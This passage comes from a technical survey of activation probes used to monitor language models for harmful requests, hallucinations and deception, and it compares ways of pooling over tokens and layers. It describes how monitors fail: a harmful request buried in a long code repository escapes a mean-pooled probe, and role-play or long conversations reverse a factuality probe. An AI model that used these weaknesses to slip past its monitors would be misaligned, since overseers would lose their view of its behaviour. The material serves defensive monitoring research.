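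Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt that declared "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. Within a few turns, the factuality probe's scores reversed, so false answers looked factual. A direction for ethics also reversed. The factuality probe might have been detecting which answer the situation called for rather than which was factual. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set and obtained a direction that was reliable with and without the prompt.

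Even this direction reversed during longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness; in another, it made claims about spiritual energy and finally described itself as a god. The probe's scores for general science questions stayed roughly stable, but on questions related to the conversation, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 78% to zero on questions about spiritual energy but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

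Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect, but a science fiction story presented as fiction had a much smaller one. When the script had two speakers argue for and against machine consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction reflects the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it represents as true.

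The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. In the largest model, it appeared about a third of the way through the layers and remained through the later ones, so choosing another layer would not have avoided it. But Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, some of them deliberately strange, and did not identify the mechanism. They reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3-14B but could not test that model on the longer conversations, because it was unreliable on those questions to begin with.

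The probe in these experiments already read the exact answer token, so choosing a different token was not the fix. Letting a linear probe read the earlier conversation as well would not necessarily fix it either. Let $r$ be +1 or −1 along the factuality direction, and let $c$ be +1 in an ordinary conversation and −1 in one that reverses the direction. The answer is factual when $r$ and $c$ match. This is the "exactly one" problem again, because adding $c$ to the score only shifts every answer in a conversation by the same amount. A linear probe would need the model to have already computed somewhere whether $r$ and $c$ match. The success with opposite-day examples suggests that training on varied contexts can sometimes find a direction that represents this match, though in this case the success did not extend to new conversations.

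### The cost of reading everything

The best linear probe on all of a text's activations is never worse than the best one on a single vector, but researchers have to learn its weights from limited data. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a probe on all activations of a 100-token text has 13.1 million weights. With 10,000 labelled texts, that is about 1,300 weights per text, far more than the probe needs to fit random labels perfectly.

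A calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose every entry of every activation has independent, bell-shaped noise with variance 1, and the two classes differ only at one location, where their means are 2 apart. With the ideal weights, AUROC would be 0.92. Now estimate the weights as the difference between class means from $n = 10{,}000$ texts, half in each class. Each weight then has an error with variance $4/n$. For a probe with $p$ weights and a distance $\delta$ between the class means, the separation between the classes' scores, in standard deviations, is about

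$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 4p/n}}.$$

A probe that reads only the right location has $p$ = 4,096, a separation of 1.68 and an AUROC of 0.88. A probe on the whole tensor has $p$ = 13.1 million, a separation of 0.055 and an AUROC of 0.52. The signal is equally strong in both cases, but in the whole-tensor probe, small errors in millions of irrelevant weights add enough noise to hide it.

The wide probe does better as more locations contain evidence, and it matches the narrow one when about 31 of the 3,200 locations each have a signal of the same strength with independent noise. Real activations overlap heavily, so the exact number means little, but wide reading clearly starts to help sooner when evidence is spread out than when one token contains all of it.

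A penalty on large weights helps, because overfitting does not depend only on the number of weights. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information for linear regression when the length of the weight vector is limited. The bound depends on the length of the input vector and the number of examples, but not on the number of dimensions. However, stacking 3,200 activations of equal length makes the input about 57 times longer. Rescaling the stack to the length of a single activation shrinks the signal from each location by the same factor, and the limit on the weights prevents the probe from fully compensating.

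Researchers can also reduce the number of weights by assuming that the property has a similar direction wherever it appears. A probe can then apply the same weights at every position and so cover more of the text. A probe that averages over tokens at one layer needs only 4,096 weights and a constant, however long the text is. An attention probe adds roughly another 4,096 to learn which tokens to emphasise.

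## How much accuracy does reading more tokens recover?

A probe can read every token at one layer without more weights, but it must then combine many activations into one score. The method of combining them matters as much as the number of tokens. Depending on the method, a probe that catches an attack in a short message may miss the same attack in a long file, or catch both but also flag most harmless files.

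### Six ways to combine tokens

Let $h_1, \dots, h_N$ be the activations of a text's $N$ tokens at one layer. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives each token the score $s_t = w \cdot h_t$. The formulas omit the constant $b$ because it shifts every score equally. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways to turn the activations into one score for the text.

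| Pooling | Score for the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_N$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t s_t$ |
| Max | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Softmax | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}$ |
| Rolling window | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{i+T-1} s_t$ |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$ |

The researcher sets the temperature $\phi$ and the window length $T$; McKenzie and colleagues used $\phi = 5$ and $T = 40$. An attention probe learns two weight vectors, $v$ and $q$. The vector $v$ scores each token, as $w$ does in the other methods, and $q$ determines how much the token counts.

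Every row of the table is a weighted average of token scores:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t s_t, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t = 1$$

A last-token probe sets $a_N = 1$ and every other weight to zero. Mean pooling gives each token a weight of $1/N$. Max pooling puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, and a rolling window divides it equally among the tokens in the highest-scoring stretch. Softmax pooling approaches the mean when $\phi$ is very large and the maximum when $\phi$ is close to zero.

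Suppose four tokens score 1, −1, 3 and 0. The last-token score is 0, the mean is 0.75, the maximum is 3, and a window of two tokens gives 1.5. Softmax pooling gives 1.21 with $\phi = 5$ and 2.59 with $\phi = 1$. Attention pooling gives 0.29 if $v$ produces the same four scores and $q \cdot h_t$ is 0 for the first three tokens and 2 for the last. Raising that 2 to 10 lowers the result to 0.0001, which is almost the last-token score.

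An attention probe can therefore reproduce a last-token probe, but only if something in the last token's activation distinguishes it from the others. In a 2025 post on attention probes, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, removed this condition by adding a learned position term to $q \cdot h_t$. As that term grows, all the weight moves to the last token. With $q = 0$ and no position term, the probe is a mean probe. EleutherAI started training with $q = 0$. The best attention probe of this kind is at least as good as the best mean or last-token probe at the same layer, but a trained one may be worse because it has more parameters to fit from the same examples.

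A mean probe can do worse than a last-token probe, no matter how much training data it gets, because it always includes the earlier tokens in its average.

"Max pooling" can refer to two methods. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, take the largest value of each activation entry across the text and then score the resulting vector, whose entries may come from different tokens. For mean pooling, the order of pooling and scoring makes no difference, because the score of the average activation equals the average of the token scores.

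All of these methods add very little computation. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues estimate about 8,000 operations per token for a mean probe and 16,000 for an attention probe. Monitoring with a second model of the same size takes about 140 billion operations per token.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained all six probes to detect "high-stakes" texts, which suggest that a model's answers or actions could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages, in pairs of similar high-stakes and low-stakes texts. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

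The test texts came from six outside datasets: conversations with an AI assistant, records of tool use, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Average length ranged from 23 tokens for the prompts to 804 for the tool-use records, compared with about 99 for the synthetic texts. GPT-4o also labelled the outside texts. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 87% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 78% of the time.

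The last-token probe consistently performed poorly. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with attention slightly ahead overall. Max pooling and the rolling window came close to them only on the doctor–patient dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that a few specific words in those dialogues reveal the stakes.

On the development data, the attention probe had the highest mean AUROC, above 0.95. On the six test sets it averaged 0.916, and softmax pooling scored slightly higher, so the order of the best methods is uncertain. Attention probes on two smaller models averaged 0.913 (Gemma-3-27B) and 0.887 (Llama-3.1-8B). All these scores are well below the 0.99 or more that the probes reached on new synthetic texts, so reading every token did not remove the loss from moving to a different kind of text. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts.

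McKenzie and colleagues explain the last token's poor result by saying that the stakes often depend on words throughout a conversation. The last token's activation can also depend on all of those words, so this explanation holds only if attention did not carry the information forward in a form that a linear probe could use.

The setup may also have disadvantaged the last-token probe. McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation with an early probe design, and the layer comparison in their appendix uses the mean probe. A last-token probe might have done better at another layer. It may also lose more accuracy from the change of texts, since a medical report ends very differently from a one-sentence question. An average over hundreds of tokens depends less on how a text ends.

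With few training examples, the mean probe did best. Softmax and attention pooling both needed more data. Attention pooling has twice as many weights as the mean probe, which might be part of the reason, but softmax pooling has the same number, so the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation. In softmax pooling, a badly estimated $w$ gives tokens the wrong scores and then puts the most weight on tokens whose scores are too high.

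Learned weights can also cause new errors. In one low-scoring example, the attention probe gave a high score to the word "jammer" but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", so it classified the text as low-stakes. In another test, a request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. That drop may come from averaging in harmless words rather than from weighting the wrong ones.

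### Results on other tasks

In the EleutherAI tests, the probes read three layers of each of two small models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The mean was generally more accurate than the last token on eleven classification datasets, which included news topics, customer requests and jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). The reverse was generally true on datasets from an earlier interpretability project, Neurons in a Haystack.

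An attention probe with eight heads (eight pairs of $q$ and $v$ whose outputs are summed) beat the mean on most of the eleven datasets. With one head, the results were mixed. On Neurons in a Haystack, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. The position term should let an attention probe match the last token, so training fell short here of what the formula allows.

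The choice of optimiser also affected the ranking. EleutherAI trained the mean and last-token probes with LBFGS, which is well suited to logistic regression, and the attention probes with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks. The mean probes did better with LBFGS than with AdamW. The eight-head probe beat every mean probe trained with AdamW but only most of those trained with LBFGS. If all the probes are trained with one optimiser, an apparent gain from attention pooling could therefore come from poor fitting of the simpler probe.

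Bajwa and Poesio's last-token probes for detecting high-stakes conversations reached an AUROC of about 0.69 on texts from other sources. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.887. The gap is only weak evidence that pooling helps, because the two experiments also used different training data.

Reading more tokens can also add almost nothing. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of news events would prove correct. Probes that read no further than the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The probe the researchers finally chose read late in the model's written reasoning and reached 0.756. Other tests in the study suggest that the extra tokens contained little new information about whether the forecast was right. For example, when the researchers made a larger model answer without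 reasoning, it gave its usual answer 67% of the time.

Pooling had a clearer effect on the probabilities than on the ranking, which is all that AUROC measures. The attention probes were persistently overconfident. The chosen probe used covariance pooling, which projects each activation onto learned directions, multiplies pairs of the results and averages the products over tokens. The multiplication makes the probe nonlinear. It ranked forecasts about as well as the attention probes did, and its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the confidence the model stated in words.

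For maths problems, the same study used last-token probes, which read the end of the reasoning just before the final answer. On competition problems unlike the training problems, they reached an AUROC of 0.894 in one version of Qwen3-8B and 0.929 in another. The best confidence measure without a probe reached 0.752 and 0.865, respectively. A token just before the answer is a good place to read because the model is about to use the results of its reasoning. The forecasting and maths scores come from different tasks, so we can't use them to judge which way of reading is better.

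Tyagi and Heimersheim offer indirect evidence. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using as few as one to ten positive examples. When they added many negative examples, the five best probes gained an average of 0.045 in AUROC on spam and 0.055 on honesty. On spam, attention probes trained on this unbalanced data ranked texts less well than the other probes, although they often caught many positives at a 1% false positive rate when trained on balanced data. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' finding that attention pooling needs more data. But Tyagi and Heimersheim describe giving the rare positives extra weight only for the other trained probes, which may have put the attention probes at a disadvantage.

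Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose which tokens their probes read according to the task. To detect unsafe responses, in which the unsafe passage can occur anywhere, their standard probes averaged activations over the response and reached AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on two datasets. To predict the right option in multiple-choice questions, where the answer comes immediately after the prompt, the probes read only the last token of the prompt and scored between 0.855 and 0.992.

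### Dilution and accumulated false alarms

Part of the disagreement between these results may come from how evidence is distributed over a text. Suppose one token scores 10 and every other token scores −1. Over 10 tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{10 - 9}{10} = 0.1,$$

and over 1,000 tokens it is

$$\frac{10 - 999}{1{,}000} \approx -0.99.$$

With a threshold of 0, the mean probe flags the short text but misses the long one, although both contain the same piece of evidence, an effect called dilution.

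Lowering the threshold for long texts would not solve the problem. If every token's score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. The suspicious token raises the mean by $11/N$, so texts with and without it are $11/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations apart. That gives an AUROC of 0.99 over 10 tokens, 0.60 over 1,000 and 0.50, about chance, over 900,000.

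Max pooling finds the suspicious token at any length. In harmless text with the same noise, the highest score is typically about 2.2 over 1,000 tokens and 3.8 over 900,000, both far below 10. But the highest harmless score does rise with length, and this causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

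$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p$ equal to 1 in 100,000, this is about 1% over 1,000 tokens and 99.99% over 900,000.

To keep the false alarm rate at 1% over 900,000 tokens, $p$ would have to be about 1 in 90 million. With bell-shaped noise, that means raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the average. A token with a score of 10, which is 11 standard deviations above the average, would still trigger the alarm, but a token 5 standard deviations above would no longer trigger it. Accumulated false alarms are therefore partly a calibration problem, and raising the threshold for longer texts mainly makes the max probe miss weaker signals.

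The mean does better when the evidence is weak and spread out. Suppose every token in a positive text of 1,000 tokens scores 0.2 higher than in a negative one. The mean scores of positive and negative texts are then 6.3 standard deviations apart, which gives an almost perfect AUROC. The maximum also rises by 0.2, but it varies so much between texts that its AUROC is only about 0.67. A customer's mood may resemble this case, while a single harmful request in a large codebase is closer to the first case.

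Attention pooling can suffer from dilution too. If the suspicious token's attention score is higher than all the others by $g$, its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^g}{e^g + N - 1}.$$

With $g = 8$, the token's weight is 0.75 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.003 in a text of 900,000. If the token again scores 10 and the others −1, the text's score falls from 7.2 to −0.96. So a probe that has learned from short texts to single out the right token can fail on long ones even if that token's activation stays the same.

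A rolling window limits dilution because each score averages only the tokens inside the window. A plain average over 10 tokens gives the suspicious stretch a score of 0.1, however long the text is. An attention-weighted average over the same window, again with $g = 8$, gives it 9.97. Longer texts still have more windows, and therefore more chances for a false alarm.

Assuming that token scores are independent makes both failures look worse than they usually are. Attention can carry evidence of an attack to later tokens, so the scores of those tokens may rise too. Neighbouring tokens also tend to have similar scores, so a text of 900,000 tokens has far fewer than 900,000 independent chances of a false alarm.

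### Prompts of a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues ran into both failures with probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained almost all of the probes on short inputs, then tested them on both short and very long ones. The harmless long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, were ordinary coding questions with whole code repositories added before or after them. The researchers built long attacks similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

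The table shows the percentage of attacks each probe missed and the percentage of ordinary harmless prompts it flagged. All but the two linear probes pass the activations through a small MLP before pooling them. "MultiMax" takes the maximum separately for each head and adds the results. The "moving average" probe keeps a running average, weighting each new token's score and the previous average equally, and takes the highest value.

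| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 1.05 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Attention, with long training texts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| Rolling-window attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 0.7 | 1.23 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 1.01 | 13.55 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.76 |
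| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 1.12 | 82.14 |

The mean linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The probe was also poorly trained. On public datasets, a linear probe from the same training code had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to settings tuned for much larger probes. But poor training also affects short inputs, so it cannot explain why the probe missed so many more long attacks. Dilution can, because averaging in harmless code lowers the scores of harmful prompts. It lowers the scores of harmless prompts too, which fits the probe's low false alarm rate on long inputs.

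The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks when trained on short texts, but only 1.34% when the training set included long ones. It could therefore find the evidence, but after training on short texts it gave that evidence too little weight. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

Rolling-window attention avoided most of that drawback. With windows of 10 tokens and training only on short texts, it missed 3.03% of long attacks at a false alarm rate of 1.23%. It seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary texts. On nine public datasets with training and test texts from the same source, its median AUROC was 0.979, against 0.983 for ordinary attention pooling.

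The probes that take a maximum over single tokens or short averages missed almost no long attacks, but their false alarms rose. The moving-average probe flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which suggests that a few alarming words were enough to trigger it.

The formula for independent tokens greatly overestimates these increases. MultiMax flagged 0.3% of the short harmless prompts. If those averaged 1,000 tokens, the formula predicts a false alarm rate of about 93% at 900,000 tokens, but the measured rate was 7.76%. For rolling-window attention, it predicts more than 99%, but the measured rate was 1.23%. Since the long prompts contained coding questions from the short test set, much of that 1.23% may come from the questions rather than the added code. Most tokens in ordinary code seem to have almost no chance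 of triggering these probes.

The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82.14% of the long prompts, which is an extreme result. This is partly because the probe adds up 20 maxima, each of which tends to rise with the length of the text, while its threshold was set on validation data that contained no long inputs. The number of heads is not the whole cause, since a rolling-window attention probe with 20 heads flagged only 1.0% of the same prompts. MultiMax probes also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 of each probe and kept the one that did best on the validation data, so the selection did not test how it would behave on long prompts.

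Kramár and colleagues did not test a last-token probe, so we cannot tell from their results how much of this accuracy a single-location probe would lose. A last-token probe produces one score per text, so it does not average the evidence away or accumulate false alarms over tokens. But it depends on the language model's attention heads to carry the evidence to the end of the prompt, and those heads can also dilute it.

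## How much does reading more layers, or the whole tensor, recover?

A probe that pools over tokens still reads only one layer, and the best layer changes with the model and the task. Reading several layers avoids having to pick one, and may also make the probe more accurate if the layers contain different evidence or different noise. A few detectors read every layer at every token.

### Two ways to combine layers

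Concatenation joins a token's activations from $k$ layers into one long vector and fits a single linear probe to it:

$$s = w_1 \cdot h^{(1)} + w_2 \cdot h^{(2)} + \dots + w_k \cdot h^{(k)} + b$$

Here $h^{(i)}$ is the activation at the $i$-th chosen layer and $w_i$ is the probe's weight vector for that layer. With 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions each, the probe has 131,072 weights and a constant. Averaging means training a separate probe at each layer and taking the mean of their scores.

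A mean of linear scores is also a weighted sum of all the activations, so the best concatenated probe is at least as good as any such average. It can do better because it fits the weights for all layers together and can give two layers opposite weights. Layer 20's vector is layer 10's vector plus everything layers 11 to 20 added, so using opposite weights to subtract layer 10's vector from layer 20's leaves only those additions.

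Suppose that along one direction, layer 10 contains only noise from the topic of the text, with a standard deviation of 1. The next ten layers add a signal that is 1 higher in positive texts, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads this direction at layer 20 has an AUROC of 0.74. A probe at layer 10 learns nothing, so averaging the two probes' scores leaves the AUROC at 0.74. A probe that reads both layers concatenated can subtract the layer 10 value from the layer 20 value, which removes the topic noise and raises the AUROC to 0.92. Real gains are probably smaller, because a single layer has thousands of other entries, and some may also track the topic, which would let a single-layer probe subtract it too.

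Averaging has an advantage when labelled texts are scarce, because each probe has fewer weights to learn and errors that differ between layers partly cancel. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) averaged deception probes at six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They turned each layer's score into a probability and left out any layer with a training loss of 0.6 or more. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on balanced classes, so this rule removes only probes that have learned almost nothing, and all six layers passed in their final probes.

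### What extra layers add

The clearest evidence for concatenation comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each probe scores every token as the model writes. In training, the scores are averaged over 16 tokens at a time, and the loss gives the most weight to the highest averages, so the probe doesn't have to flag a harmless opening in a harmful exchange.

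Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get round the model's safeguards. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, meaning the model gave harmful content and the probe never flagged it. Probes that read fewer layers all did worse.

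All of these probes were linear, so nonlinearity cannot explain the gain. But they also read every token, and the experiment covered one model and one area of misuse, so we can't infer from it how much a last-token probe would gain from more layers. Reading more layers adds little computation. The same researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

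In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) kept the token fixed at the end of the response and varied which layers the probe read. Their probe compresses every layer's activation to 128 numbers and runs a transformer of one or two layers over the resulting sequence. They compared it with a linear and a nonlinear probe that each read only the last layer. The table gives the average AUROC on two sets of factual questions and one reasoning task.

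| Model | Linear, last layer | Nonlinear, last layer | Transformer, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

Across the five models, the nonlinear probe scored 0.003 higher on average than the linear one, and reading all layers added another 0.010. The second gain may only reflect that the last layer is a poor place to read. A linear probe at a good middle layer might do as well as reading all layers. In Gemma 2B, a linear probe on the output of one well-chosen attention head scored 0.735, higher than the all-layer transformer.

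Suresh and colleagues also report that reading all layers worked better than probing individual layers when the test questions came from outside the training domains. A fixed layer is riskiest in this case because the best layer for the training questions may not suit the new ones.

*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* describes the signal that predicts upcoming errors as distributed throughout the network. Combining layers still may not help, because a second layer that carries the same evidence is useful only if its noise differs from the first layer's.

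### How ACT-ViT reads the whole tensor

Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed ACT-ViT, a detector that reads all layers and all tokens of a response. It adapts the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. In the earlier example of a 100-token response from a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the full activation tensor is 32 × 100 × 4,096.

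ACT-ViT first pools the 32 layers into eight groups of four, keeping the largest value of each entry within a group. This leaves a tensor of 8 pooled layers by 100 tokens by 4,096 entries. Each token keeps its own column, and zeros fill the unused columns when a response is shorter than 100 tokens. Each pooled layer can mix values from all four layers in its group, so the network cannot subtract one of those layers from another. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may discard useful information.

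A linear adapter then shortens each vector, for example from 4,096 entries to 128. It uses the same matrix, with 524,288 weights in this example, at every layer and token. The tensor now has 102,400 numbers, 128 times fewer than at the start. Sharing one matrix is reasonable because the residual stream keeps neighbouring layers similar and the language model applies the same weights to every token.

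Next, the network cuts the tensor into patches. In one version, each patch covers all eight pooled layers at one token, which makes 100 patches of 1,024 numbers each. Other versions use patches of one layer by one token, or four layers by two tokens. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and learned position codes record which layers and tokens it came from.

Finally, a small transformer converts the patches into a score for the whole response. In the networks for a single dataset, it has one or three layers, each with four attention heads. As in an attention probe, a token's weight can vary between responses.

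Heavier pooling keeps most of the gain over a single-location probe. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the single-location probe gave an AUROC of 0.806 and the usual 8 by 100 grid gave 0.880. A 4 by 20 grid, with a tenth of the cells, gave about 0.86, which is roughly three quarters of the gain.

### Results on 15 model–dataset pairs

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on the same three language models and five datasets as in their heatmaps, which gives 15 model-dataset pairs. They selected the single-location probe on validation data. They trained ACT-ViT separately on each pair, and also jointly on all 15 training sets with one adapter per language model. They also trained a plain MLP on each pair, with the pooled tensor as input in one long list of numbers.

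| Model | Dataset | Single-location probe | Plain MLP | ACT-ViT, one dataset | ACT-ViT, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | HotpotQA with context | 0.668 | 0.595 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| Mistral-7B | Movies | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Mistral-7B | IMDB reviews | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.834 | 0.843 |
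| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA with context | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.700 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3-8B | Movies | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3-8B | IMDB reviews | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.941 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.782 | 0.843 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA with context | 0.750 | 0.726 | 0.764 | 0.783 |
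| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies | 0.932 | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IMDB reviews | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.861 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Mean | | 0.825 | 0.792 | 0.844 | 0.855 |

When trained on the same data, ACT-ViT scores 0.019 higher than the probe on average. It scores lower on 4 of the 15 pairs, by at most 0.010, and the difference for Mistral on IMDB reviews is 0.0002. HotpotQA without context and TriviaQA account for 80% of the total gain, and the average gain on the other nine pairs is less than 0.007.

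Joint training raises the average gain to 0.031. The joint network beats the probe on every pair except Mistral on IMDB reviews. Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the joint training with three random seeds, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.007. Averaged over the three runs, Llama on IMDB reviews is also a tie (0.9357 against 0.9358).

The probe scores for Mistral on HotpotQA conflict, and those for Llama on TriviaQA conflict by less, but using the other values would raise the probe's mean by only 0.001. In a tougher comparison, where the probe uses whichever of the six token positions did best on the test data, ACT-ViT beats the probe by 0.017 with separate training and 0.028 with joint training.

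Both detectors take little compute. Training ACT-ViT on one pair took 10 to 27 minutes on a single GPU, compared with 2 to 6 minutes for the full sweep of probes. Scoring a response took about 10 microseconds.

### Transfer to new models

A single-location probe works only on the model it was trained for. Another model may have activations of a different length. Even if the lengths match, the entries need not correspond, since two models can compute the same function with their entries in a different order. ACT-ViT's adapters are meant to convert each model's activations into a common form that the rest of the network can process.

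To test this, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained ACT-ViT on two of the three language models, froze everything but the adapter, and fitted a new adapter for each dataset of the third. The mean AUROC was 0.847, slightly above the 0.844 from training the whole network on one dataset. The adapted network beat the single-location probe on 13 of the 15 pairs. *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, a blog post by members of the ACT-ViT team, compares this to ordinary probing with a much more powerful feature extractor, since only one linear layer is newly trained.

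That linear layer has about half a million weights, compared with a few thousand in a probe. The extra weights alone do not explain the result, because a plain MLP adapted in the same way averaged only 0.793. The frozen part of ACT-ViT must have learned something useful for the third model.

The language model was new in this test, but the frozen network had already trained on all five datasets, using answers from the other two models. The same problem affects a test that Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe as generalisation to unseen datasets. They held out one model–dataset pair at a time, trained the network on the other 14, and applied it without adapting it. It beat the best measure based on output probabilities on 13 of 15 pairs. But the training data still included the other two models' answers on the held-out dataset, and the held-out model's answers on the other four datasets. A stricter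 test would remove a dataset for all three models.

Transfer could still save a lot of labelling. For Mistral on HotpotQA, an adapter fitted to about 1,000 labelled answers did better than a single-location probe fitted to all 10,000. Someone first has to label the answers for the other 14 model-dataset pairs, so the saving comes when the network is reused.

### Where the gain comes from

ACT-ViT differs from a single-location probe in several ways, so we can't credit its whole gain to reading more locations. Joint training accounts for 0.011 of the gain, more than a third of the total. That part must come from the additional training data or from what the datasets have in common, because the model reads the same tensor with or without joint training.

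The other 0.019 could come from more locations, from nonlinearity, or from both. The plain MLP uses more locations and is nonlinear, yet it scores 0.033 lower than the probe on average and lower on 14 of 15 pairs. It probably overfits, because such a network with 128 units in its first layer has about 419 million weights in that layer and only 8,000 texts to fit them. It also has to learn separately what an error looks like at each token. ACT-ViT uses the same adapter and patch weights everywhere, so what it learns from an example at one token also applies at the others.

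A transformer that reads a whole response can still score lower than a linear probe that reads a single location. LOS-Net, an earlier transformer-based detector by some of the same researchers, reads the model's output probabilities across the response instead of its activations. It scored 0.027 to 0.071 below the probe on the nine pairs where Bar-Shalom and colleagues report its results.

Much of ACT-ViT's advantage may come from finding one good token. On TriviaQA, where ACT-ViT gains a lot, the linear probe that Orgad and colleagues placed at the exact answer token reached 0.85 with Mistral and 0.83 with Llama. ACT-ViT trained on one dataset reached 0.834 and 0.843, respectively. The two experiments used slightly different sets of answers, but the scores are close enough to suggest that one vector would often be enough if the probe read it at the right token. ACT-ViT would still have a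 practical advantage, because it does not need a language model to find the answer token.

Padding is another possible cause. The zeros after a short response indicate its length to the network, and wrong answers may tend to be longer or shorter than right ones. The last token's activation may also contain some information about length, but probably in a less obvious form.

Six control experiments on the same texts would help to separate these causes:

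| Control | Possible cause it tests |
|---|---|
| A small MLP at the probe's chosen location | Nonlinearity |
| A linear probe at the exact answer token | Finding the right token |
| ACT-ViT on all layers of one token, then on all tokens of one layer | Layers and tokens separately |
| An attention probe over the pooled tensor, with a linear score for each vector | Wide reading without a deep network |
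| Single-location probes trained jointly through adapters | Extra training data |
| A classifier that knows only the length of the response | Padding |

### Other comparisons

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran similar controls for deception instead of wrong answers. They trained four kinds of probe on the same six layers, using about 153,000 transcripts. Two kinds, an average of six linear probes and an average of six small MLPs, read only the last token before the end-of-turn marker.

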